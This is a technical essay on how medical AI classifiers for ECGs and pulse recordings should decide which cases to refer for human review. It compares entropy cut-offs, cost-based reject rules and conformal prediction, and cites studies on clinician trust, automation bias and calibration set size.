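In hospitals, setting ECGs aside can create more work than false alarms do. In the Utrecht triage study, van de Leur and colleagues found that only 2.6% of ECGs, about 26 in a month, raised an acute alarm but needed no follow-up. If the network had also set aside a fifth of the recordings, as the ensemble of Barandas and colleagues did on familiar data, the cardiologists would have had about 200 more ECGs to read that month. Most would have been less urgent than an acute alarm, but a reader can't know that before opening them, and a long list of mostly harmless recordings can cause alarm fatigue, just as frequent false alarms from a monitor do.

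Delay matters as much as volume. If a clinic sends 500 flagged recordings at once to one reader who takes a minute over each, the average patient waits just over four hours. That wait hardly affects $h$ for AF, but it could bring $h$ close to zero for a blocked coronary artery, however good the reader is. An emergency department that can't guarantee a reading within minutes would probably do better to treat an uncertain ECG as an alarm when the patient has symptoms.

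### What clinicians do with displayed uncertainty

Doctors want software that can decline to answer. One radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." It is less clear whether doctors make better decisions when the software reports uncertainty, and the available experiments come from imaging, not ECGs.

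In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians assessed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans, with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. With the display, their trust rating for the AI rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their time per case fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most among residents, the least experienced group, from 2.8 to 3.7. The time saved would help with the workload, but trust and speed are improvements only if physicians still notice when an outline is wrong, and the trust ratings and times don't show whether they did.

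Experience affects how readers treat a wrong suggestion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a study in which 20 residents read breast images with AI risk estimates, some of them deliberately wrong. The odds of following a wrong estimate were less than a tenth as high for advanced residents as for early-stage residents. Early-stage residents were also moderately confident in the wrong estimates, while advanced residents had almost no confidence in them.

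Readers also reject correct suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors looking for early cancer in the gullet, AI support increased the number of correct choices, but examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions in nearly 16% of cases. Experienced examiners were especially reluctant to follow them.

These findings affect what the screen should show next to an ECG that the system has set aside. The model's tentative diagnosis is far less reliable on these ECGs than on others. In the data of Barandas and colleagues, between 55% and 68% of the flagged predictions were wrong. A junior doctor on a night shift who sees "normal rhythm, low confidence" may adopt the diagnosis, overlook the warning and miss the patient's condition, just as if the system had never flagged the ECG. Asking the reader to record a diagnosis before seeing the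 software's would reduce that risk but take longer for each ECG. A trial could test whether the extra time is worthwhile by randomly showing or hiding the tentative diagnosis on flagged ECGs and comparing the reviewers' recall.

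## Why an entropy cut-off and a high-recall threshold pick out different patients

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, predictive entropy peaks at a probability of 0.5. If a miss does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, the decision threshold is 0.05, and the hardest decisions are for patients with probabilities near that threshold. A hospital that combines this low threshold with an entropy cut-off therefore sends cardiologists the patients with probabilities around 0.5 instead.

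### Three patients

Suppose a well-calibrated network gives three patients probabilities of 0.04, 0.15 and 0.50 of having an emergency, and that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19. If a patient's probability of an emergency is $p$, clearing them does $19p$ units of harm on average, and raising an alarm does $1-p$.

| Probability | Entropy (bits) | Cost of clearing | Cost of an alarm | Better action | Its cost |
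|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.96 | Clear | 0.76 |
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 2.85 | 0.85 | Alarm | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 9.50 | 0.50 | Alarm | 0.50 |

An entropy cut-off of 0.5 bits selects every patient with a predicted probability between 0.11 and 0.89 for review. This includes the patients at 0.15 and 0.50, although both would raise an alarm anyway. The diagnosis is most uncertain at 0.50, but the decision is easy because the expected loss from clearing the patient is 19 times that from raising an alarm. The patient at 0.04 goes home without a review, although one in 25 such patients has an emergency and the two actions have nearly the same expected loss.

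The entropy cut-off can also harm patients directly. If the reviewer works through a queue, a patient with a 50% chance of an emergency waits in it instead of triggering an alarm.

Unlike entropy, the expected cost of the better action peaks at the threshold probability of 0.05. It rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to 0.95 at the threshold, then falls slowly back to 0 at a probability of 1. Lowering the entropy cut-off doesn't fix the mismatch, because including the patient at 0.04 would require a cut-off of 0.24 bits, and the software would then also set aside patients at 0.95, who almost certainly have an emergency.

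### Where the two rules agree

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the expected loss of the better action is the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. Entropy rises and falls with this loss, so both rank patients in the same order. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the best rule for this case. If each error has a loss of 1 and a review has a loss of $c$, the software should set aside for review every patient whose probability is from $c$ to $1-c$. An entropy cut-off of 0.5 bits matches $c=0.11$, so a hospital that adopts it acts as if both errors were equally bad and a review were 11% as bad as either.

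The agreement holds for two outcomes but can fail for three or more, even when all errors are weighted equally, because entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread across the less likely diagnoses.

Judging entropy by accuracy tests it under the conditions that suit it best, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equal errors. Dong (2026), in *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning*, reports that accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.939 when the model answered only the half of cases with the lowest entropy. This gain is weak evidence of how well entropy would work on a task where a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm.

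Confidence carries some information even when costs vary. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives every case its own cost and lets models abstain on the cases with the lowest confidence, measured as the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. As models abstained on more cases, the cost-weighted error on the rest generally fell on all five datasets. But these results compare two training methods that both abstain by confidence, so they don't show whether abstaining by expected cost would have worked better.

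### Chow's rule and the price of a review

The general answer goes back to C. K. Chow, who published the standard rule for classifiers that may decline to answer in 1970. Chow's rule gives review a cost of its own, $C_R$, and sets a recording aside when the better of the two actions costs more than that. For a yes-or-no diagnosis this means

$$\min\{\,p\,C_{FN},\ (1-p)\,C_{FP}\,\} > C_R \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{C_R}{C_{FN}} < p < 1-\frac{C_R}{C_{FP}}$$

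If a missed emergency costs 19, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.11, the software should send every patient with a probability between 0.6% and 89% to review. An entropy cut-off of 0.5 bits has the same upper limit but a lower limit of 11%, so it omits everyone between 0.6% and 11%, some of whom have an emergency that a review could find. If a review costs 0.6, the range for review shrinks to between 3% and 40%. The patients at 4% and 15% then go to review, and the patient at 50% sets off an alarm at once.

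The band disappears if a review costs too much. Its lower end stays below its upper end only if

$$C_R < \frac{C_{FP}\,C_{FN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

which is 0.95 in the example. In the Utrecht triage study, an alarm was itself a request for a cardiologist to look at the ECG, so a review would cost about as much as a false alarm. Software of that kind should only raise an alarm or clear the patient. Setting ECGs aside makes more sense where an alarm sets off something expensive, such as activating the catheter laboratory.

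*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) tested the idea on diabetes data from 768 women, with a fixed review cost and seven sets of error costs. Setting cases aside helped in only three of the seven, those with the highest error costs relative to the value of a correct answer. In the most extreme of these, the rule set aside 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of those without. The calculation leaves out the benefit of a correct diagnosis that a reviewer makes later, so it understates the value of review. The test set included only about 77 women.

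It can be difficult to assign a cost to a review, since a cardiologist's time and a patient's stroke have no common unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that two other ways of posing the problem lead to the same kind of rule. A hospital can fix the highest average error cost it will accept on answered cases and answer as many as possible, or it can fix the share of cases it answers and minimise their average error cost. Either way, it should choose the action with the lowest expected cost for each patient and refer the patient for review if that cost is above a cut-off. A department whose cardiologists can read 50 extra ECGs a day could send them the 50 with the highest expected cost.

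Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if it puts recordings in the same order as expected cost. Entropy is not proper when the costs are unequal. In the example, entropy takes the values 0.04, 0.15 and 0.50, but expected cost is lowest at 0.50 and highest at 0.15.

### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns every review the same fixed loss and assumes the reviewer is correct, but reviewers also miss emergencies and raise false alarms. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points that account for both the loss from a review and the expert's error rate.

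Medicine has an older version of the same calculation. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer split the treatment threshold in two when an imperfect test is available. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should rule the disease out without a test. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without waiting for one. If the test itself is free and harmless, the two thresholds follow from its recall and specificity:

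$$\text{lower odds}=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\times\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{\text{recall}}\qquad \text{upper odds}=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}\times\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{recall}}$$

If the reviewer is treated as a test, one with 95% recall and 95% specificity is worth consulting when the probability of a heart condition is between 0.3% and 50%. The two physicians in the Amsterdam watch study had 79% recall and 82% specificity on the recordings the watch could not classify. For them, the range is only about 1% to 17%, even if their time costs nothing. Above 17%, their misses would do more harm than the false alarms they prevented. An entropy cut-off of 0.5 bits would send them every patient with a probability between 11% and 89%, most of whom should have set off an alarm without a review.

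### When the probability itself is wrong

All of these rules assume that $p$ is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for declining to answer. Ambiguity rejection covers cases in which the model can't recover the right answer, for instance because sick and healthy patients look alike on the available data. Novelty rejection covers cases that differ too much from the training data. Expected cost handles ambiguity well, but on an unfamiliar recording it multiplies an unreliable probability by the cost of a missed condition. If a network gives an unseen disease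 a probability of 0.001, the expected cost of clearing the patient is 0.019, so the recording looks safe.

Entropy can still help here because it often rises on unfamiliar recordings, as it did on many of the unseen heart attacks in the study by Barandas and colleagues. But for a yes-or-no diagnosis, predictive entropy is computed from $p$ alone, so it adds no information about the recording beyond $p$. Extra information has to come from the spread over several diagnoses, disagreement within an ensemble or a separate anomaly filter.

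Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can change the value of a review without changing the expected cost. Suppose all five members give one patient a probability of 0.04, while four members give another patient 0 and the fifth gives 0.20. The average is 0.04 for both, so they have the same entropy (0.24 bits) and expected cost (0.76). But mutual information, which measures the disagreement, is 0 for the first patient and 0.10 bits for the second.

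Suppose each ensemble member is equally likely to be right and a reviewer could tell which one is. Four times in five, the reviewer would clear the patient on whom the members disagree, at no cost. One time in five, the right probability would be 0.20 and an alarm would cost 0.80. The average cost would fall from 0.76 to 0.16. For the patient on whom all members agree, knowing which member is right would change nothing.

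### Expected cost against confidence in a pulse-sensor study

The most direct comparison of the two ways of filtering comes from Bench, whose 2026 study detected AF from a light-based pulse sensor, not an ECG, and used a deliberately simplified model of costs. The average cost per person screened is

$$\bar C=C_{\text{screen}}+\pi(1-\text{recall})\,C_{FN}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})\,C_{FP}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence of AF. Screening costs \$376 for everyone, for a device and a nurse visit. A false alarm costs \$690, for a two-week patch monitor and a doctor's appointment. A miss costs the \$44,929 price of treating a stroke multiplied by the chance that the untreated patient has one within a year. Bench used three values for that chance, and each gives its own decision threshold:

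| Yearly stroke risk if AF is missed | Cost of a miss | Miss relative to false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | \$1,123 | 1.6 times | 0.381 |
| 3.7% | \$1,662 | 2.4 times | 0.293 |
| 5.5% | \$2,471 | 3.6 times | 0.218 |

These ratios are much lower than the 19 to 1 used above. They also depend on Bench's choice to set the cost of a correct alarm to zero, which isolates the consequences of wrong decisions. At the paper's listed prices, confirming AF, a year of anticoagulants, a follow-up visit and the expected cost of bleeding add up to about \$4,116, more than the \$2,471 for a miss in the highest-risk group. If the model had included these costs, an alarm would not have been justified at any probability of AF, because leaving it undetected would always have been cheaper. These prices leave out what a stroke means to the patient, so they can't settle how bad a miss is.

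The probabilities came from Venn-Abers recalibration, fitted on recordings from 34 people who were not in the test set. Writing $p_0$ for the lower and $p_1$ for the higher of the two estimates that the method makes for each recording, the final probability is

$$\hat p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

The formula minimises the worst-case penalty over the interval and pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when the interval is wide. For an interval from 0.05 to 0.35, the midpoint is 0.20 but the formula gives 0.27. A threshold of 0.218 would therefore flag the patient if we used the formula but not if we used the midpoint.

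Bench then compared two filters. The confidence filter sets aside the recordings with probabilities closest to 0.5. The cost filter sets aside those with the highest expected cost, which is the fixed cost of screening plus $\hat p\,C_{FN}$ for a patient the software would clear or $(1-\hat p)\,C_{FP}$ for one it would flag.

With no filter, recall on the original signals was 40%. With half the recordings set aside by the confidence filter, recall over all patients would be 21% if nobody reviewed them and 89% if a reviewer found every case of AF among them. With added noise, the corresponding figures would be 31% and 83%.

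Assuming perfect review is optimistic. Reviewers can misread traces, and some may also take a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians on simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, withholding AI predictions that could have done harm. Withholding them led clinicians to leave more patients who needed treatment untreated.

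The table compares the two filters on the original signals, with half the recordings set aside and the penalty for a miss at its highest. Bench ran the cost filter with both the usual threshold of 0.5 and the cost-based threshold of 0.218.

| | Confidence filter, threshold 0.5 | Cost filter, threshold 0.5 | Cost filter, threshold 0.218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses set aside | 2,816 | 3,014 | 98 |
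| False alarms set aside | 368 | 0 | 4,919 |
| Correct alarms set aside | 1,097 | 0 | 1,941 |
| Correct all-clears set aside | 3,408 | 4,675 | 731 |
| Recall on answered cases | 66% | 84% | at least 88% |
| Recall over all patients, no review | 21% | 40% | 57% to 65% |
| Recall over all patients, perfect review | 89% | 92% | at least 92% |

The recall figures are calculated from Bench's counts. The last column gives limits because the paper does not list the misses left among the answered cases at a threshold of 0.218. At most 450 can remain, the number the cost filter leaves at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold reduces the expected cost of some recordings and increases it for none, so the cost cut-off cannot rise and the filter reaches at least as low a probability as before.

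At a threshold of 0.5, the cost filter sent reviewers only recordings that the model would have cleared, and these included 87% of the misses. It withdrew no alarms, so recall without review stayed at 40%. For a hospital that can't change the threshold in the software it bought, the cost filter makes better use of reviewers than the confidence filter, which also withdrew 1,097 correct alarms.

At a threshold of 0.218 the pattern reversed, and 89% of the recordings set aside were positive calls. This happens because the expected cost of clearing a patient rises steeply up to the threshold, while the expected cost of an alarm falls slowly above it. For example, the expected cost exceeds \$400 for cleared patients with probabilities between 0.16 and 0.218, and for flagged patients with probabilities between 0.218 and 0.42. The band is 3.6 times as wide on the alarm side because a miss costs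 3.6 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss cost 19 times as much, nearly all of the band would be on the alarm side.

The lower threshold reduced the misses, and the filter at 0.218 mostly removed false alarms. Without the filter, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.218 cut missed AF recordings from 3,464 to at most 548, which puts recall at 90% or more. But false alarms rose from 409 to at least 4,919, so specificity fell from 96% to 49% or less. The filter then sent many of those false alarms to the reviewer, along with a third of all AF recordings.

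Bench's own measure was the cost per answered recording, summed over answer rates from 10% to 100%. On the original signals, the cost filter with its own thresholds lowered this total by 3.5%, 8.1% and 13.2% at three increasing costs per miss. With the threshold held at 0.5, the total fell by only 1.5%, 3.0% and 5.5%, so more than half the gain came from moving the threshold. The total includes the \$376 screening cost, which no filter can change, so the cost of errors fell by a larger percentage.

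Noise weakened the result when costs were nearly equal. The cost filter was 0.5% worse than the confidence filter at the lowest cost for a miss and 12.9% better at the highest. Neither filter can compensate for probabilities that no longer distinguish sick from healthy people. With the strongest noise, the network labelled 93% of all recordings as AF, and the two filters differed by about half a percent at most.

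The cost model has clear limits, most of which Bench acknowledges. It assigns a year's stroke risk to every missed 25-second recording, although a wearable may catch the same patient's AF minutes later. It also assigns no cost to the recordings set aside, so it can't show which filter would be cheaper once follow-up is included. In the test set, 38% of recordings showed AF, many times the share in a screening programme, where false alarms would make up far more of the total cost.

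### Disputed costs

The main objection to using expected cost is that people disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Entropy can be calculated without weighing errors, but expected cost requires someone to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed heart attack. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out that the original threshold model in medicine did not explicitly include the decision-maker's values and preferences.

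These preferences differ. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* asked 152 patients and 164 physicians to choose between treatments with different risks, and the two groups weighed the risks differently. Patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of major bleeding outside the skull and 16 times the weight of less serious bleeding. Medical risk varies too. Under Bench's three thresholds, a patient with a 30% probability of AF would get an alarm at a yearly stroke risk of 3.7% or 5.5% but not at 2.5%. A single threshold built into the software can't suit all of these patients.

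Any cut-off arguably involves a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, even if no one states it. A threshold of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad, and an entropy cut-off does the same, though the assumption is harder to see. Few cardiologists would defend that assumption for a blocked artery if they saw it written down.

People often need to agree only roughly on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the three-patient example, anyone who thinks a miss is between 6 and 24 times as bad would make the same decision about all three. If a department's cardiologists put the ratio anywhere from 10 to 30, their thresholds run from 3% to 9%, and they disagree only about patients whose risk falls in that range. It would make sense to review those patients, because the choice of ratio changes what happens to them.

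Researchers can also compare models over a range of costs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) argues that if one model is the most useful at every relevant threshold, a hospital can choose it without settling the exact costs. If the best model changes with the threshold, the hospital has to combine the results across thresholds, which again requires assumptions about costs. A Brier curve, for instance, holds the sum of the two error costs constant as the threshold changes. In Bench's prices that sum changes, because a false alarm stays at \$690 while the price of a miss more than doubles.

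Clinicians can supply the weights themselves. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* tries to quantify how they already weigh harms intuitively. For example, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. These numbers reflect the clinician's values, though, which the Japanese study suggests may not match the patient's.

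The last option is to set limits instead of assigning weights to different errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets two limits on how many cases the classifier may reject. Limits are easier to agree on, since a department usually knows how many ECGs its staff can read. But any limit still implies a trade-off between reviews and missed emergencies. For example, accepting 50 more reviews to find one more emergency implies that finding it is worth at least 50 reviews.

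The stroke risk that determines Bench's thresholds is already in many patients' records, so a clinic could use it to set each patient's AF threshold in ECG software. An emergency department has less time to ask about preferences and would need a default threshold. Bench warns that a cost shown without the model behind it can look more objective than it is. If a report reads "12% chance of a blocked artery; alarm set at 5% because a miss counts as 19 false alarms", the doctor can see and dispute the judgement behind the alarm, which an entropy of 0.53 bits doesn't show.

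## Limiting the miss rate: conformal prediction and the number of cases needed

A hospital that doesn't want to assign a numerical penalty to a missed heart attack can instead decide what share of heart attacks it is prepared to miss. Conformal prediction keeps misses to that share, on average, by choosing the threshold from a calibration set of labelled ECGs held out from training.

### The tenth-lowest score

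To limit misses of one condition, the procedure is:

1. Collect ECGs from $n$ patients who have the condition, one per patient.
2. Run the network on them and sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the miss rate to allow, $\alpha$, and compute $k=\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
4. Raise an alarm for every new patient whose score is at or above the $k$-th lowest.

With 199 patients and $\alpha=0.05$, $k$ is 0.05 × 200, or 10, so the threshold is the 10th lowest score. Nine of the 199 patients have scores below it.

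Suppose a new patient with the condition arrives, making 200 sick patients in all. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, each of the 200 places in the ranking is equally likely. The software misses the new patient only if their score is among the ten lowest of the 200, so

$$P(\text{miss})=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

Tied scores can only lower this figure. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration patients and the new patient are equally likely to have arrived in any order.

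The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for an overconfident network and even for a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, a threshold at the 10th lowest would still catch 95% of sick patients, but the software would also flag about 95% of healthy ones. The procedure limits misses, while the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the network.

It also needs a minimum number of sick patients. With fewer than 19, $k$ rounds down to zero, and the only way to keep a 5% limit is to raise an alarm for everyone. A 1% limit needs at least 99.

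### Why sick patients need their own cut-off

The most common form of conformal prediction gives each patient a list of possible diagnoses and limits how often the true one is missing. The limit applies to the average over all patients, sick and healthy together. Coverage is the share of patients whose list contains the true diagnosis.

Suppose the calibration set holds 999 people, 10 of them with AF, and the target is 95% coverage. The cut-off is then the 50th lowest of the probabilities that the network gave to each person's correct answer. If the ten people with AF have the ten lowest probabilities, they all fall below the cut-off, and the software would leave AF off the list of every patient like them. Recall for AF would be zero, but coverage on the calibration set would still be 95%, since only 49 of the 999 lists would lack the right answer.

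A milder version of this occurs with skin photographs. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, calibrated a network on 500 images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met its target only because coverage for harmless moles, the most common class, exceeded it. Coverage for the other six classes, including melanoma, fell short.

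ECG software can have the same weakness. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, used one threshold for 23 diagnoses in PTB-XL. They limited the average share of a patient's true findings missing from the list, $\hat R$, by choosing the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

For a single condition this gives the earlier rule, since 9 misses among 199 patients make the left side 10/200. With all 23 diagnoses and a 10% target, the average share missed on new recordings was 10.0%, and the software listed 2.9 diagnoses per ECG. At a 5% target, it missed 5.4% and listed 4.1. Comparing each ECG with the ten most similar training recordings shortened the lists only slightly, from 2.92 to 2.86 at the 10% target.

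The average miss rate can stay low even if the model misses every case of a rare condition. "Normal ECG" is one of the 23 findings and is correct for 44% of the test recordings, so listing it on those recordings brings the average much closer to the target. Only 8 of about 2,200 recordings showed the Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, a sign of an extra electrical pathway that can cause dangerously fast rhythms. Missing all eight would add at most 0.4 percentage points to the average. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences of a miss depend on the finding, and leave separate limits for each diagnosis to future work.

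Class-conditional conformal prediction sets those separate limits. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it takes one cut-off from the scores of sick patients and another from the scores of healthy ones. Suppose the 10th lowest score among 199 sick patients is 0.08, and the 10th highest among 199 healthy patients is 0.30. The software then clears patients who score below 0.08, raises an alarm for those above 0.30 and reports "either" for those in between. Each cut-off limits its own error rate to 5% on average.

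If the network separated the groups better, the cut-off for sick patients could be higher than the one for healthy patients, and a score between the two would fit neither answer. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* therefore allows four results for a pulse recording: AF, not AF, both or neither. It treats "both" as uncertain and rejects recordings with the result "neither".

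A cut-off taken from sick patients alone also does not depend on prevalence. If a hospital moves the software to a screening programme where AF is rarer, the limit on misses still holds, as long as the recordings of people with AF look the same in both places. Pooled coverage can fall below its target when prevalence changes, as it did when Mehrtens and colleagues changed the mix of healthy and cancerous tissue in a test set.

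The cost is data. Eight recordings of the Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern are too few to set even a 10% limit, which needs nine.

### Heart attacks sorted into three groups

In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs*, a conference abstract, Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a network that detects heart attacks. They used PTB-XL and sorted recordings into high-risk, low-risk and uncertain, with thresholds meant to keep the error rate below 10%. They compared three methods:

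| Method | What it limits | Left uncertain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conformal prediction | Nothing | 0% | 0.923 |
| Split conformal | Average error over all patients | 15.2% | 0.932 |
| Class-conditional | Average error within each group | 13.3% | 0.943 |
| Learn-then-test | Error rate, with high probability | 22.7% | 0.861 |

The abstract gives the 10% target but not the error rates achieved or the number of heart attacks in the uncertain group. The recall of each method is therefore unknown, both on answered cases and over all patients. Even if the 10% limit applied to heart attacks separately, the software could label one in ten of them as low-risk, a high miss rate for an emergency department.

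The AUCs appear to cover only the recordings that each method classified, so they compare different sets of patients. Learn-then-test had a lower AUC than the plain network, although it set aside the most recordings as uncertain. That could happen if the uncertain group included most of the heart attacks that the network had ranked fairly well, leaving those it had ranked worst among the classified recordings, but there is no explanation in the abstract.

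As in the Utrecht study, a heart attack that left no visible sign on the trace may not count as a miss, because experts labelled PTB-XL from the traces. As future work, the researchers want to use the method in ambulances, where patients and recording conditions differ from those in PTB-XL.

### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% in the first example is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but a hospital collects only one and uses the resulting threshold for months. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual guarantee is therefore falsely reassuring when the set is small.

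The risk is easy to calculate. The true miss rate exceeds some value $r$ only if fewer than $k$ of the $n$ calibration scores fall in the lowest fraction $r$ of all sick patients' scores, so

$$P(\text{true miss rate}>r)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}$$

The table applies this to four calibration sets, all with an average miss rate of exactly 5%.

| Sick patients | Threshold | Chance that the true miss rate is above 7% | Chance that it is above 10% |
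|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 25% | 14% |
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 21% | 6% |
| 199 | 10th lowest | 10% | 0.4% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 0.4% | Almost zero |

Even with 199 patients, there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%. Kladny and colleagues found the same pattern on images of bowel tissue, with a target of 90% coverage. When they calibrated on 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

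A hospital can be more certain of keeping its miss rate below a limit by choosing a lower threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a similar rule, which sorts the scores of one class and picks one as the threshold so that the error rate stays below its limit with high probability. To be at least 95% sure that the true miss rate is below 5%, a hospital with 199 sick patients would use the 5th lowest score instead of the 10th. The average miss rate would then be 2.5%, but the lower threshold would raise more false alarms.

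Garcia, Sarin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk stratification through class-conditional conformal estimation*, used ambulance data to test separate cut-offs for sick and healthy patients when predicting serious heart events within 30 days. Their cut-offs ruled out such events better than two standard risk scores did. Across several datasets, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit 96% of the time, but the miss rate did so only 77% of the time. Such failures are possible because the guarantee applies only to the average. They were probably more common for misses because patients who have a heart event are usually the smaller group, so their cut-off is based on fewer cases.

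### When new patients differ

The guarantee also depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients. Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, using EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity. On a task that sorted recordings into six types of event, all four conformal methods fell well short of the target coverage when the test recordings came from people who were not in the calibration set. The gap was smaller on a simpler task, labeling recordings as normal or abnormal.

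In that test, the calibration recordings came from the same group of patients as the training recordings. A network may give more confident scores to patients it was trained on than to new patients, which would make the cut-off too strict for new patients. Calibration patients should therefore be as new to the network as the patients it will be used on.

The results on randomly divided EEG recordings are harder to interpret. The standard method reached only 53% against a target of 80%, while a method that calibrates each recording on the most similar ones reached 87%. A random division should satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the standard method's 27-point shortfall suggests some other flaw in the experiment, which the paper doesn't explain.

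Noise also breaks the assumption. The pulse-sensor study calibrated only on clean signals, so its guarantee did not cover the noisy signals on which one network missed most AF cases. The researchers chose clean signals so that the cut-off would reflect the detector's own uncertainty, which is reasonable for an experiment. For daily use, the calibration set would need to include noisy recordings in realistic proportions.

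A new calibration set can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues recalibrated their tissue classifier on 1,000 images from new clinics, and coverage returned to its target. A hospital that buys new ECG machines would have to recalibrate on its own patients, and to limit the miss rate it would need enough patients with the condition.

### Meeting the target with "either"

Software can meet its coverage target while giving almost no useful answers, because a list containing both "sick" and "healthy" is never wrong. Adetunji and Oyewusi (2026), in *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, tried to predict premature birth from recordings of the womb's electrical activity in 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early. The model's AUC was 0.49, no better than chance, but its coverage was 89.7% against a target of 90%.

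The model reached that figure by predicting both outcomes in 72.7% of cases. About 17% of its predictions gave only the correct outcome and 10% gave only the wrong one, so its single-outcome predictions were 62.4% accurate. Predicting a full-term birth for every woman would have been right 87% of the time.

Mehrtens and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show that coverage is a poor guide to whether single answers are correct. Software with 90% coverage might give a correct single answer for 80% of patients, a wrong one for 10% and "either" for 10%. It might also answer "either" for 90% and give a wrong single answer for the other 10%. Both cases meet the target, although all the single answers in the second are wrong. The researchers therefore advise against using conformal prediction to pick out reliable answers.

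In practice, predictions are often more accurate when the method gives a single answer. In *Smarter Together*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) used class-specific cut-offs to support language models that read heart-rhythm and sleep recordings. Precision, the share of the models' positive answers that were right, was 95% to 97% on the confident recordings and 71% to 78% on the uncertain ones. Mehrtens and colleagues saw a similar difference on skin images but attribute it to the network's own confidence scores, which a simple confidence cut-off could use equally well.

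Other methods limit errors among the cases a model answers. Mehrtens and colleagues used one that looks for a confidence cut-off above which accuracy reaches a chosen level with high probability. As they excluded more low-confidence images, the accuracy the method could guarantee eventually fell, because too few images remained to support the estimate. It could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images of lymph-node tissue than with 1,000.

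The problem is worse when there are few possible answers. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into harmless and cancerous, most lists contained both groups at high coverage targets. A triage system that must choose between "emergency" and "no emergency" has the same difficulty. Its developers should report how often its lists contain both answers, along with coverage.

### How many sick patients are enough

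A hospital that already has a threshold can test it directly on patients known to be sick. If the true miss rate were $\delta$, the chance of seeing no misses among $n$ of them would be $(1-\delta)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of $\delta$ or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\delta)}$$

For a miss rate under 5%, the answer is 59 sick patients. For one under 1%, it is 299. The same kind of calculation gives larger numbers once the test turns up misses:

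| Misses seen | Sick patients needed to support under 5% | Sick patients needed to support under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The hospital has to fix the threshold and the number of patients beforehand. If it keeps adding patients until the result looks good, the 95% no longer holds.

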